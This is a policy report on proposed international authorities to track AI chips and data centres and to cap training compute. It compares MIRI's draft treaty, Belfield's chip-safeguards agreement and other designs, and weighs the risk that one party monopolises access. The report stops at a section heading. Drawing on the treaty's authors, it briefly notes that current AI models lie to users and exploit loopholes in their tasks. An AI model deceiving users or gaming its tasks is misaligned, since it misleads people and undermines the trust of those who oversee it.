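# A global authority over AI chips, data centres and algorithmic efficiency, and the risk of monopolised access

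## What the authority would watch, and who holds computing power now

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, and a few American companies own most of them. Several writers and governments have proposed an international body to track these chips, the data centres that house them and the research advances that let developers do more with the same hardware. The body would also set rules on who may use the chips' computing power, or compute. The proposals use different names for this body, but this report uses "the authority" for all of them.

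No body with these powers exists. For now, governments act alone or in small groups. For example, the United States restricts the sale of AI chips and their components to China, and a state can regulate the data centres within its borders.

There are roughly four views on whether to go further. Some writers want the authority to cap the compute that anyone in the world may use to train a model. Others would give states access to chips if those states accept safeguards, meaning declarations, inspections and measurements that show whether they keep their commitments. A third group worries mainly about the countries and people with almost no compute, and wants the authority to extend access to them. A fourth group opposes any central authority, often arguing that a body that decides who may use advanced AI would itself hold a monopoly over it.

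### How compute becomes capability

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The technical ingredients of a capable model are data, algorithms and compute. Data are the examples the model learns from. Algorithms are the instructions for learning, including the model's layout and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Compute is the hardware that runs this procedure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds human talent, on which the other three depend.

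During training, the chips run the model on examples, measure its errors, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce those errors, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Running the trained model to produce answers, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the parameters. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training took, but a developer may serve a billion users with a model it trained once, so the total computing used for inference can be large.

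OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of AI hardware from company filings, customs records and satellite images. Within the R&D half, experiments used more compute than final training runs, at least in 2024. An authority that watched only final training runs would therefore miss most of OpenAI's computing.

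The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. The figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a Chinese data centre, imply that one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶. Real training runs reach only part of the peak speed, so they need more chips or more days to reach the same total.

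Chips differ in speed, so counting them is misleading. The usual fix is to convert the counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times that of the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The H100-equivalent works best as a unit for training. Running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, which the conversion ignores. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that in the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while compute by the usual measure grew 2.6-fold. An authority that counted only H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

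Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets per unit of compute. Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP of training to reach some exam score, and a year later a better method reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10²⁴. Algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. Now suppose a law applies to every model trained with more than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would cover the older model but not the newer one, though the two are equally capable. So if an authority measured only hardware, its rules would become looser each year as methods improved, though estimates differ on how quickly.

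### The path of a chip

Nvidia accounted for 65.5% of the AI compute that the main chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google had about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei of China about 3%. Google's shipments had roughly doubled by the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole market has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so Google's share has probably changed little.

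A factory needs lithography machines to print the design onto silicon. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. Most of these are not AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four leading American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, while phones, personal computers and networking equipment took much of the rest. An inspector at a TSMC plant would therefore have to pick out the AI chips from a much larger output.

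The next two steps serve AI almost exclusively. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Packaging then connects the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, and TSMC dominates this step too. Market shares for both steps are uncertain. Closelooknet (2026), an anonymous site whose figures are only roughly reliable, estimates that the two Korean firms hold about 88% of the memory market, and that TSMC and ASE, another Taiwanese company, hold about 75% of advanced packaging.

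Epoch AI has firmer numbers on the buyers. The same four American designers take 80–85% of TSMC's main line of advanced packaging, and in the second half of 2025 they used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027.

Server assemblers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro come next. They build the finished chips into racks, which makes the chips harder to follow. Nvidia and its rivals record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be an assembler rather than the company that will use the chip, and weeks or months can pass before the hardware runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were working, or 12 million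 if installation is assumed to be slower. A chip registry, meaning a record of every AI chip with its owner and location, would need an entry for each of these handovers.

The chips end up in data centres. One of the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. It holds 1.475 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts, by Epoch AI's latest count. Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, holds just over a million. Many owners rent out their capacity through the cloud. Amazon had 30–31% of the whole cloud market, including non-AI services, in 2025, Microsoft about 20% and Google about 13%, according to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026).

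### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips it designed itself. Meta had roughly a tenth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, a smaller share than any one of the leading American firms.

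These are the newest ownership figures, but they are a year old, and the market more than doubles every year. If sales kept to that trend, the chips sold in 2026 have more total computing power than all earlier chips combined. Each owner's share may have changed less than the totals, but the shares are still only approximate.

Companies also use chips they do not own. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are Epoch AI's median estimates, and they are very uncertain. DeepMind's figure, for example, could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mostly from Amazon and Google, which also develop rival models.

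Together, the five developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents, well under half of the working total. The rest goes to smaller developers, to the algorithms that choose advertisements and posts on social media, and to AI for images, biology and robots. A rule for the leading AI developers would therefore miss most of the world's AI chips. A rule for chip owners would reach five companies and cover about 70% of the stock, including many chips used for ordinary commercial work.

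### Countries

China's share of the world's AI computing power ranges from 5% to 21%, depending on the measure. The estimate based on ownership leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* instead uses customs records to estimate which country chips ended up in, and includes Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total available to Chinese users, including rented and smuggled compute.

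An older method adds up the performance of known clusters of AI chips. Its data, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10–20% of the world total, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, caution that the Chinese entries are lower bounds. The highest figure for China covers all types of computing. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, attributes it to Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

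| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five largest firms only) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Country where AI compute ended up, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute within reach of Chinese users | no figure | about 12% | ChinaTalk |
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Computing of all kinds, 2026 | 46% | 21% | Li |

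The customs-based estimate is the best guide to where the hardware is, because it is recent and does not depend on which data centres owners choose to publicise. The United States is far ahead on every measure of AI compute, but the choice of measure would still matter in a negotiation. A quota proportional to ownership would give China about half as much as one proportional to location.

Plans for new construction point to more concentration. The United States had 67% of the power capacity of AI-oriented data centres in 2024 and would have 73% in 2030 if companies build what they have announced, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). Ten countries would then hold 93%. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less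 compute than one site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.

Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that 32 countries had AI data centres and more than 150 had virtually nothing, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The team looked at nine cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe and found 225 cloud regions (clusters of large linked data centres), of which 132 had AI chips, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* explains. Their count of countries is the best available, but it is probably a little low because the method misses smaller local providers and private sites such as Colossus 2. The count also does not measure the size of the data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI site in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

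Hosting data centres gives a state legal power. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) starts from the idea that a state can govern AI through the data centres in its territory, and shows how unevenly that possibility is spread around the world. But *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building locally does not guarantee sovereignty when a foreign company runs the site.

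### Why proposals start with the chips

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for governing AI through its hardware. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. They are quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed. Hardware is also excludable, meaning a seller can refuse to supply it, and very few firms make it.

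Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia shows how much outsiders can detect. Epoch AI followed its construction by satellite. Analysts concluded that the first building was working in June 2025 because the fans on its cooling towers were blurred in the images, and in May 2026 they noted cars outside another building. They estimated the site's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about one-eighteenth of Colossus 2's, based on the cooling equipment, company statements and the kinds of chips Huawei had available. The images did not show the chips themselves, and the estimate for the newer buildings relies partly on a reported figure for how full the racks are. In September 2026 Epoch's satellite survey covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The rest was at sites the group had not yet mapped.

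High-bandwidth memory is the best evidence that a seller can withhold hardware. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of it to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American export controls closed that market, and China's own memory makers could not fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, and that Huawei's total output of AI compute will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Smugglers have moved a substantial number of finished chips into China, but the controls have clearly held back Chinese production. This effect may not last, as Epoch expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as China's domestic supply grows.

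Algorithms can't be monitored the way chips can. Unlike a chip, which can be in only one place and takes a factory worth billions to make, a training method may fit in a few pages or in the head of an engineer who changes jobs. Others can copy it without the original owner losing it. The standard example is the Transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, which Google researchers published in 2017 and any developer could then use. Sastry and colleagues point out that its inventors needed about as much data and compute as researchers already had, so monitoring hardware would have given no warning of it.

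Trained models have the same problem. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters (making it an "open-weight" model), anyone with enough hardware can run it, and no one can recall the copies. The authority would therefore have firm control over computing power but weak control over the other ingredients of AI. Controlling computing power would also be less effective for specialised systems, some of which can do dangerous things with little of it.

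### Who could monopolise access

Monopolised access means that some party controls who else may use advanced AI or the compute behind it. A firm could gain that control through ordinary business. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns that powerful suppliers of AI hardware might bundle products to shut out competitors, or use partnerships that escape merger review. A developer could also outgrow the rest. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's working compute and keep expanding a third faster than everyone else, they will have about 80% within five years. The author calls the calculation naive, and it assumes that chip factories and investors keep up. Neither company owns the chips, so the cloud firms would also have a strong bargaining position.

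A state can monopolise access without owning any compute if it controls a step in the supply chain that others cannot replace. The United States comes closest to monopolising access today, because nearly three-quarters of the hardware is on its soil, the leading chip designers are subject to its law, and its export controls reach suppliers abroad. It has used this power on friendly countries too. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* cites a *New York Times* report that a company in the United Arab Emirates agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia chips.

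But no state controls the whole supply chain. The lithography machines come from the Netherlands, the processors from Taiwan and most of the memory from South Korea, so a lasting blockade needs partners, and control would naturally fall to a group of states. Phillips-Robins and colleagues openly recommend a similar arrangement, in which a coalition of democracies pools sites, electricity, capital and supply chains to lead in AI ahead of authoritarian governments. Such a coalition would spread access among its members, but a country outside it would face one gatekeeper, where it now faces several, and could no longer play suppliers off against each other.

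The authority could become the monopolist. If it kept the only complete chip registry and could refuse permission for a training run anywhere, it would have a power that no company or government has now, and so would whoever controlled its votes or staff. Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute but list the centralisation of power among its dangers. They recommend exempting small-scale AI computing from the rules and building procedural safeguards into every control.

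## The case for an authority that caps AI training worldwide

Some writers would accept a very powerful authority because they are more afraid that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. The most detailed plan to prevent this is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its premise, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, is that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe.

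### Why no state could stop alone

Training sets a model's billions of parameters automatically. Nobody can read them well enough to know why a model made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what people want, and Scher and colleagues conclude that developers are not on course to solve it before they reach superintelligence. As evidence, they cite current models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to stop them.

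Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend this claim about alignment, and the misbehaviour of current models falls well short of proving it. But their policy does not depend on the claim being certain. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not accept this risk, since they already guard against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

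A government that shares the fear still has a reason to keep developing AI, because its rivals will. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but no other country did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A cap therefore has to cover every country, and since the main powers do not trust each other, each must be able to check that the others comply.

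Scher and colleagues' figure of six months may be too low. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause, Gan (2026) points out that a follower advances partly by picking up what the leader has already done. This help fades as the gap closes, so a leader that paused alone would stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, though the follower would still catch up.

Scher and colleagues also consider less demanding plans. Governments could wait until the danger is clearer, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They could build defences, but some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than the defence. Or developers could have AI systems do the alignment research, though early systems might be too weak or too untrustworthy for the job. The objection to waiting is the strongest, because it holds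 even for someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy.

### The limits on training

The draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. A technical body (the authority) would run the system under a council on which both countries hold a veto. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not make better ones.

The treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not. The treaty also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train models that predate it. Many of those are open-weight models, which no one can recall, but the authority could still try to stop people from substantially improving them.

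The main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is deliberately below the frontier. By August 2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed it, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then near the state of the art, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and because they expected training methods to improve. They compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

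Much of that margin has probably gone. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 could match what took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. To restore the original margin, negotiators would have to start with a threshold of roughly 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The draft lets the authority revise its thresholds, subject to the council.

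Before starting a training run in the middle band, the developer must report it and submit all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The authority can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

The inspectors also check the code against a list of permitted training techniques. This keeps new methods out of medium-sized runs, and an unlisted method would be a sign that someone had been doing forbidden research. The authority can exempt uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, and training runs for these may exceed even 10²⁴ FLOP under its supervision.

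### Why sixteen chips

Anyone could evade these limits by training a model in an unmonitored building, so the draft requires every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

Scher and colleagues calculate the number by assuming that the chips work at 8-bit precision, at which an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training achieves half of this peak. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. At that rate, 10²² operations take 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ take a hundred times as long, or two years. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore pass the approval threshold without permission in about a week, but would find it impractical to reach the level of the outright ban.

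Larger clusters get there much faster:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

On the same assumptions, the 1.475 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 would reach the banned level of training compute in about eleven minutes. Real runs can't use that many chips so efficiently, but the calculation shows why the treaty has to cover chips already sold as well as new ones. A few thousand hidden chips would be enough for a forbidden run, even if they were a tiny share of the world's stock.

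A lower limit would be safer in theory, but it would cover more ordinary owners and be harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals have that many. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

The obvious way to evade the rule is to split a training run between several small clusters. Ten groups of 16 chips, working together with no loss of efficiency, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days. The draft tries to prevent this by counting chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on a task. It also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster and bans research into training across scattered sites.

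### Registers, transfers and factories

Each state would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and give the authority a register of them. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would have to update it every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move AI chips, even within a country, would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until the authority certified its destruction.

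Chips would still belong to their current owners. A large data centre could stay where it is once it had cameras, inspectors and other safeguards. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

The 120-day deadline looks optimistic given the draft's own timetable. Under that timetable, set out in an appendix, states would register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10, those of 100 by day 100 and those of 16 in the second year. The early registrations would cover most of the world's computing power, because most of it is in large sites, but for many months no state could be confident that its rivals had declared everything.

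New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. The authority would track each chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared facility. If it could not track a factory's chips, that factory would have to stop making AI chips until it could. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the council's unanimous consent, because a state might join, build up its own factories and then leave.

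The draft also allows the council to cap the number of AI chips made each year, an option that may matter more than its small place in the draft suggests. In Gan's model, if compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves other states less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. If Gan is even roughly right, they would need the production cap from the start.

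Some critics would go further and destroy the chips. A state that left the treaty with its data centres intact could advance its AI quickly, whereas rebuilding the whole industry might take it a decade or more. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips because people benefit from running existing models, and would rely on inspection and the threat of punishment to deter cheating. Punishment would start with measures such as sanctions, but as a last resort members could sabotage or bomb the hardware of a state that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed.

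### Why the draft restricts research

Better methods would steadily erode the limits on hardware. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week. If it falls sixtyfold each year, the highest estimate that MIRI's researchers cite, the same drop would take less than 14 months. Progress also comes in jumps. The Transformer cut the compute required by a factor of about 7, according to one estimate, which equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

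So the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the compute thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide

The authority would sort AI research into projects that may continue under monitoring and projects that must stop. States could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

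Scher and colleagues write that they are "not excited about the prospect of restricting research". As precedents, they cite a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default and a 1975 agreement among biologists to hold back from certain genetic experiments. Enforcement would rely on interviews, informants and the small size of the field, which they estimate at around 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies.

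This is the hardest part of the draft to defend, but the draft needs it for the reasons given above. There is also no settled answer on which research a halt should cover. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which takes this treaty as its model, leaves that question open.

### The argument for acting early

Barnett (2026), who helped to write the draft treaty, argues in *The Closing Window* that the many governments that see no need for a cap today should still protect their ability to impose one later. The argument is that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the finished model. The authority can therefore concentrate on large clusters as long as no catastrophically dangerous model exists. Once such a model exists, the authority would have to monitor small clusters too.

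Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that no copy survives. Ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips, and the parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates how easily they could undo each:

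| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | better training algorithms; new kinds of AI, or large gains from running models for longer; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI that can operate without human help |
| Difficult | chips in unknown hands; chip production that no one can track; training spread over small sites; research limits that fail; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical shifts, such as a war between the United States and China |
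| Possible | tricks that defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; a lack of credible punishment |

Barnett based the ratings on judgement rather than measurements, but the pattern is plausible. Most of the reversible items are political, and governments do change their minds. The nearly irreversible ones involve knowledge or copies of software, which governments cannot take back by treaty.

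Barnett finds no clear point of no return on any of these routes and concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty is a problem for the treaty, because nobody can be sure the window is still open. The draft lets companies keep running existing models on the assumption that these can't do much to bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues made that judgement in August 2025. A year later, Barnett listed the companies' race to automate AI research among the trends closing the window, so negotiators would need to test the assumption again before relying on it.

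For now, Barnett recommends steps that would not stop any AI training: locating AI chips, keeping chipmaking in a few places, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and opening talks between the United States and China. Barnett also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and having them rent computing power through the cloud, since a few large data centres are easier to track. This would make small users even more dependent on the handful of companies that own most of the hardware.

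### Locks in the chips, or a single developer

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would put more of the enforcement inside the chips. A sealed supervisor processor would count a chip's operations and halt it when a training run reached its limit, but this needs years of development. A quicker option is a licence that lets a chip do a fixed amount of arithmetic, then stops it until a regulator renews the licence. Manufacturers might be able to add this through software updates within a year, though skilled attackers could forge the licences.

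Al Ramiah and colleagues would supplement these locks with a chip registry, identity checks on large cloud customers, production quotas and an oversight body modelled on the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. A panel of experts would revise the threshold as methods improved, so the plan does not rely on a research ban. This intrudes far less on scientists than a ban would, but it does nothing to slow the progress that makes the threshold obsolete. Whoever issued the licences could also switch off hardware that someone else had bought, which is more direct control over access than any inspector would have.

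Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible first ceiling, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four set numbers, with bans starting at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. These groups broadly agree on the danger, so the thousandfold spread suggests that the thresholds reflect how cautious each group is, and that nobody has evidence of where the danger begins.

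Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make an older and more radical proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They would ban advanced AI development everywhere except in one highly secure international institution. They suggest limiting everyone else's training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, with cloud companies blocking larger ones. The institution would begin with models no stronger than existing ones, and build stronger ones only after showing that these were safe. Member states would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as medical breakthroughs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) soon turned the moratorium into draft treaty language.

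MAGIC would monopolise access by design. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising safety research could slow it down, and that security may require keeping most members out of the most advanced work. Those members would have to trust the institution to share. The MIRI draft avoids this at first, because it lets nobody train a frontier model. But one of its possible conditions for ending the halt is a globally monitored development project, which could look a lot like MAGIC. The draft leaves open who would control such a project.

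Hausenloy and colleagues expected national bans in the United States and a few other countries to come before any treaty. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills for such bans in the United States and the United Kingdom, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. The reasoning behind the MIRI draft implies that a national ban would only delay superintelligent AI unless other countries followed. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will for a full agreement did not exist.

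### The reply to the charge of authoritarianism

A treaty that gathers the world's AI chips into monitored sites, inspects training code and keeps track of researchers would be useful to a repressive government. Scher and colleagues admit this but consider the present course more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight and few means of removing them. The treaty would prevent that and give societies time to set up institutions that could handle such power.

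Scher and colleagues add that many of the treaty's powers are familiar. The United States already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest that shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency could limit the abuse of any new powers.

The strength of this case depends on how close superintelligence is. If it is a few years away and its makers could control it, a small group with unlimited power is clearly the greater threat, and the surveillance of some thousands of researchers is a small harm by comparison. If it is decades away, the treaty's powers would be in place for decades before the danger they are meant to prevent. The treaty's safeguards are also weaker than its powers. The draft protects whistleblowers and confidential data in some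 detail, but it lets each state set its own penalties for forbidden research and run the agency that enforces them. An authoritarian member would therefore have an internationally approved reason to monitor its scientists, with few limits on how it treated them.

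## The case for chip access in return for safeguards

The MIRI draft depends on the United States and China agreeing at the outset. Other writers propose a scheme that a few friendly governments could start without China. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control most of the steps in making advanced AI chips, so almost every other country has to buy from them. These five could sell chips to any state that accepts safeguards and to no others. Even states that weren't much worried about AI would then have a commercial reason to join, and the authority could start with a few members and grow.

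Members could keep building more capable models as long as they followed the rules. Anyone who shares MIRI's view that present methods will probably end in catastrophe would find this far too weak. The offer should appeal more to governments that want the benefits of advanced AI and think testing and security can make the risks acceptable.

### From national rules to a chip agreement

Belfield (2024) sets out the fullest design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The paper proposes AI equivalents of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes civilian nuclear energy, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Both would build on national laws.

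The national laws would apply to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few leading models. Companies would have to notify the government before such a run, explain how they protect the model from theft, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests.

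Each duty would become stricter as models became more dangerous. Companies that at first only had to give notice would later have to assess the risks, and eventually perhaps ask for permission. Inspectors would check the data centre reports, and regulators could block the release of a model that failed its tests. Security would need to improve the most. RAND, an American research institute, grades it from level 1 to level 5, and Belfield found in 2024 that no AI company had reached level 3, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. A company that refused to follow the rules could not buy large numbers of chips.

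When Belfield wrote, the United States required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the executive order behind that requirement in January 2025, so the American part of this foundation is weaker than Belfield assumed.

An International AI Agency would then align the national laws. It would set common standards, check whether states met them, and promote access to AI, for example by training staff, helping to build computing infrastructure and running joint projects for the public good. Belfield takes this double role from the IAEA, whose statutory aims are to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to prevent military use. An agency that only inspected would have little to offer a country without a leading AI company.

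The Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the standards. The NPT forbids its members to export nuclear material to states that have not accepted IAEA safeguards, and this agreement would do the same for large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. A state that wanted chips would pass the required laws and let the agency check them. Members could sell to the state once the agency certified it, but if it broke the rules they would stop selling until it complied again. Belfield would exempt ordinary computing. Advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips, and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

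Belfield expects both institutions to develop in phases:

| Phase | International AI Agency | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National AI safety institutes test the next leading models | Members give each chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry |
| 2 | The institutes share data and run joint tests | Each company in the supply chain answers for the chips it handles, subject to random audits |
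| 3 | Governments agree common safeguards at AI summits | Manufacturers build security features into the chips |
| 4 | The agency starts to check compliance, mostly from a distance | Members withhold chips from states outside the agency |
| 5 | The agency tries out inspections of data centres | – |

The early phases require few resources. A basic registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The security features in phase 3 might include renewable licences like those Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

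The later phases could take a long time. Belfield notes that the IAEA began with limited rules for research reactors and small power stations, and that its standard inspection agreement came thirteen years after its founding. The whole AI regime might take "years or decades". Belfield also expects the agency to start without China, because of general hostility between China and the United States, China's objections to American export controls, and Western fears of espionage.

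Belfield's final proposal is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and their companies would carry out the largest training runs together. Belfield models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's contribution affects how early it gets the aircraft. Belfield ranks the project against private and national ones on seven criteria and puts it first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility. These rankings are judgements. The project would concentrate the most advanced AI in one institution, much as MAGIC would.

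### Chips for Peace

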